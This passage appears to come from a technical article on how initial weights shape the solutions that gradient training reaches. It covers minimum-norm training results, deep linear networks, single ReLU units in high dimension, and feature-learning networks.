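| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| SGD | 1.82% |
| SGD with weight decay | 1.74% |
| Minnorm training, full batch | 1.52% |
| Minnorm training, mini-batches | 1.46% |

The best method made about 36 fewer mistakes per 10,000 images than plain SGD. The experiment did not vary the initial weights, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from removing them.

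For ReLU networks, keeping the weights small also favours different functions from keeping them close to their initial values. With one-dimensional inputs, Jin and Montúfar contrast their cubic splines with earlier work on infinitely wide networks with the smallest total squared weights. Those networks minimise total absolute curvature, which a function made of straight segments can do. Minnorm training and antisymmetrical initialisation therefore need not produce the same function, even though both remove the effect of the initial output.

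### Deep linear networks

Deep linear networks are not linear in their weights, so they show what changes outside the linear regime. In the example with training input $(1,1)$ and label 2, suppose the model predicts $a\,(u^\top x)$, where $u$ is the first layer and $a$ is the second-layer weight. Training starts at $u=(1,0)$ and $a=1$. Gradient flow raises $a$ to about 1.30 but leaves the null-space part of $u$ at $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$. The final linear function has weights $au\approx(1.65,0.35)$. The one-layer model started from the same function and ended at $(1.5,0.5)$, so the second layer increases the leftover error.

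Starting with a zero output does not guarantee the minimum-norm solution. If $a$ starts at 0 and $u$ at $(1,0)$, the initial function is zero everywhere, but training ends at about $(1.54,0.46)$ instead of $(1,1)$. Starting with $u=(0,0)$ and $a=1$ does give the minimum-norm solution.

Chatterji and Long prove that a network of any depth computes the minimum-norm solution if its first layer starts at zero and training reaches an exact fit. In their simulations, starting the last layer very small also worked, although they could not prove that it does in general. Their hidden layers were ten times as wide as the inputs and outputs combined. In such wide layers, the random null-space parts of the many hidden units largely cancel, which cannot happen with the single unit in the example.

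They conclude that depth can make overfitting more benign in these networks only if the initial function already resembles the true one.

### ReLU units in high dimension

With ReLU units, even a start in the row space can lead away from the minimum-norm solution. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* gives a precise result for one or two trained units and inputs with very many dimensions. For one unit, the minimum-norm solution is the shortest weight vector that fits every positive label and outputs zero on the examples with negative labels. Its distance from the solution that gradient descent finds is of order

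$$\sqrt{\frac{n_-}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}},$$

where $n_-$ is the number of negative labels. Constant factors depend on the sizes of the labels.

The difference comes from the first step. The proof assumes small starting weights for which the unit is active on every example. The first update adds a multiple of each input, negative for those with negative labels. The unit is then inactive on the examples with negative labels and receives no further gradient from them, so their contribution stays in the weights. Most of that contribution is unnecessary in the minimum-norm solution. If all the labels are positive, the two solutions coincide.

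Both the distance and the length of the minimum-norm solution are small in absolute terms. In this regime the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, and the solution's length is of order $\sqrt{n_+/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$, where $n_+$ is the number of positive labels. With equal numbers of positive and negative labels, the distance therefore stays a fixed fraction of the solution's length as the dimension grows.

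The difference still has little effect on test error, because both solutions predict almost zero on new inputs. With 1,000 examples, a million isotropic input dimensions and random labels of $\pm1$, typical predictions are about 0.02. The theorem requires more than $n^2$ effective dimensions, and with that many, the training data carry little information about a new input. The theorem therefore can't be used to predict test error when the network learns something useful.

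The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary random initialization, which can leave a single unit inactive on some examples with positive labels. With two units of opposite sign, each fits the labels of its own sign, and the result is again near the minimum-norm solution but never equal to it. The cases of more units and moderately high dimensions remain open, except for special initializations in which different units are active on different examples.

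### Networks that learn features

The exact formulas for wide networks do not apply to networks that learn features, meaning networks whose hidden layers change substantially during training. The kernel then changes too, so the trained network is no longer the fit to the labels plus a remnant of the initial output. Large initial weights still often raise the test error, and shrinking them can help.

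In diagonal linear networks, a zero initial output does not by itself determine which solution training reaches. The network's two parts cancel at the start, as in antisymmetrical initialisation, but the solution still depends on the scale of the initial weights.

For some networks, training may not minimise any norm. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* cites a counterexample with three data points and a single ReLU unit. In that worst case, the only guarantee is that the trained weights are at most twice as far from the starting weights as the closest solution is.
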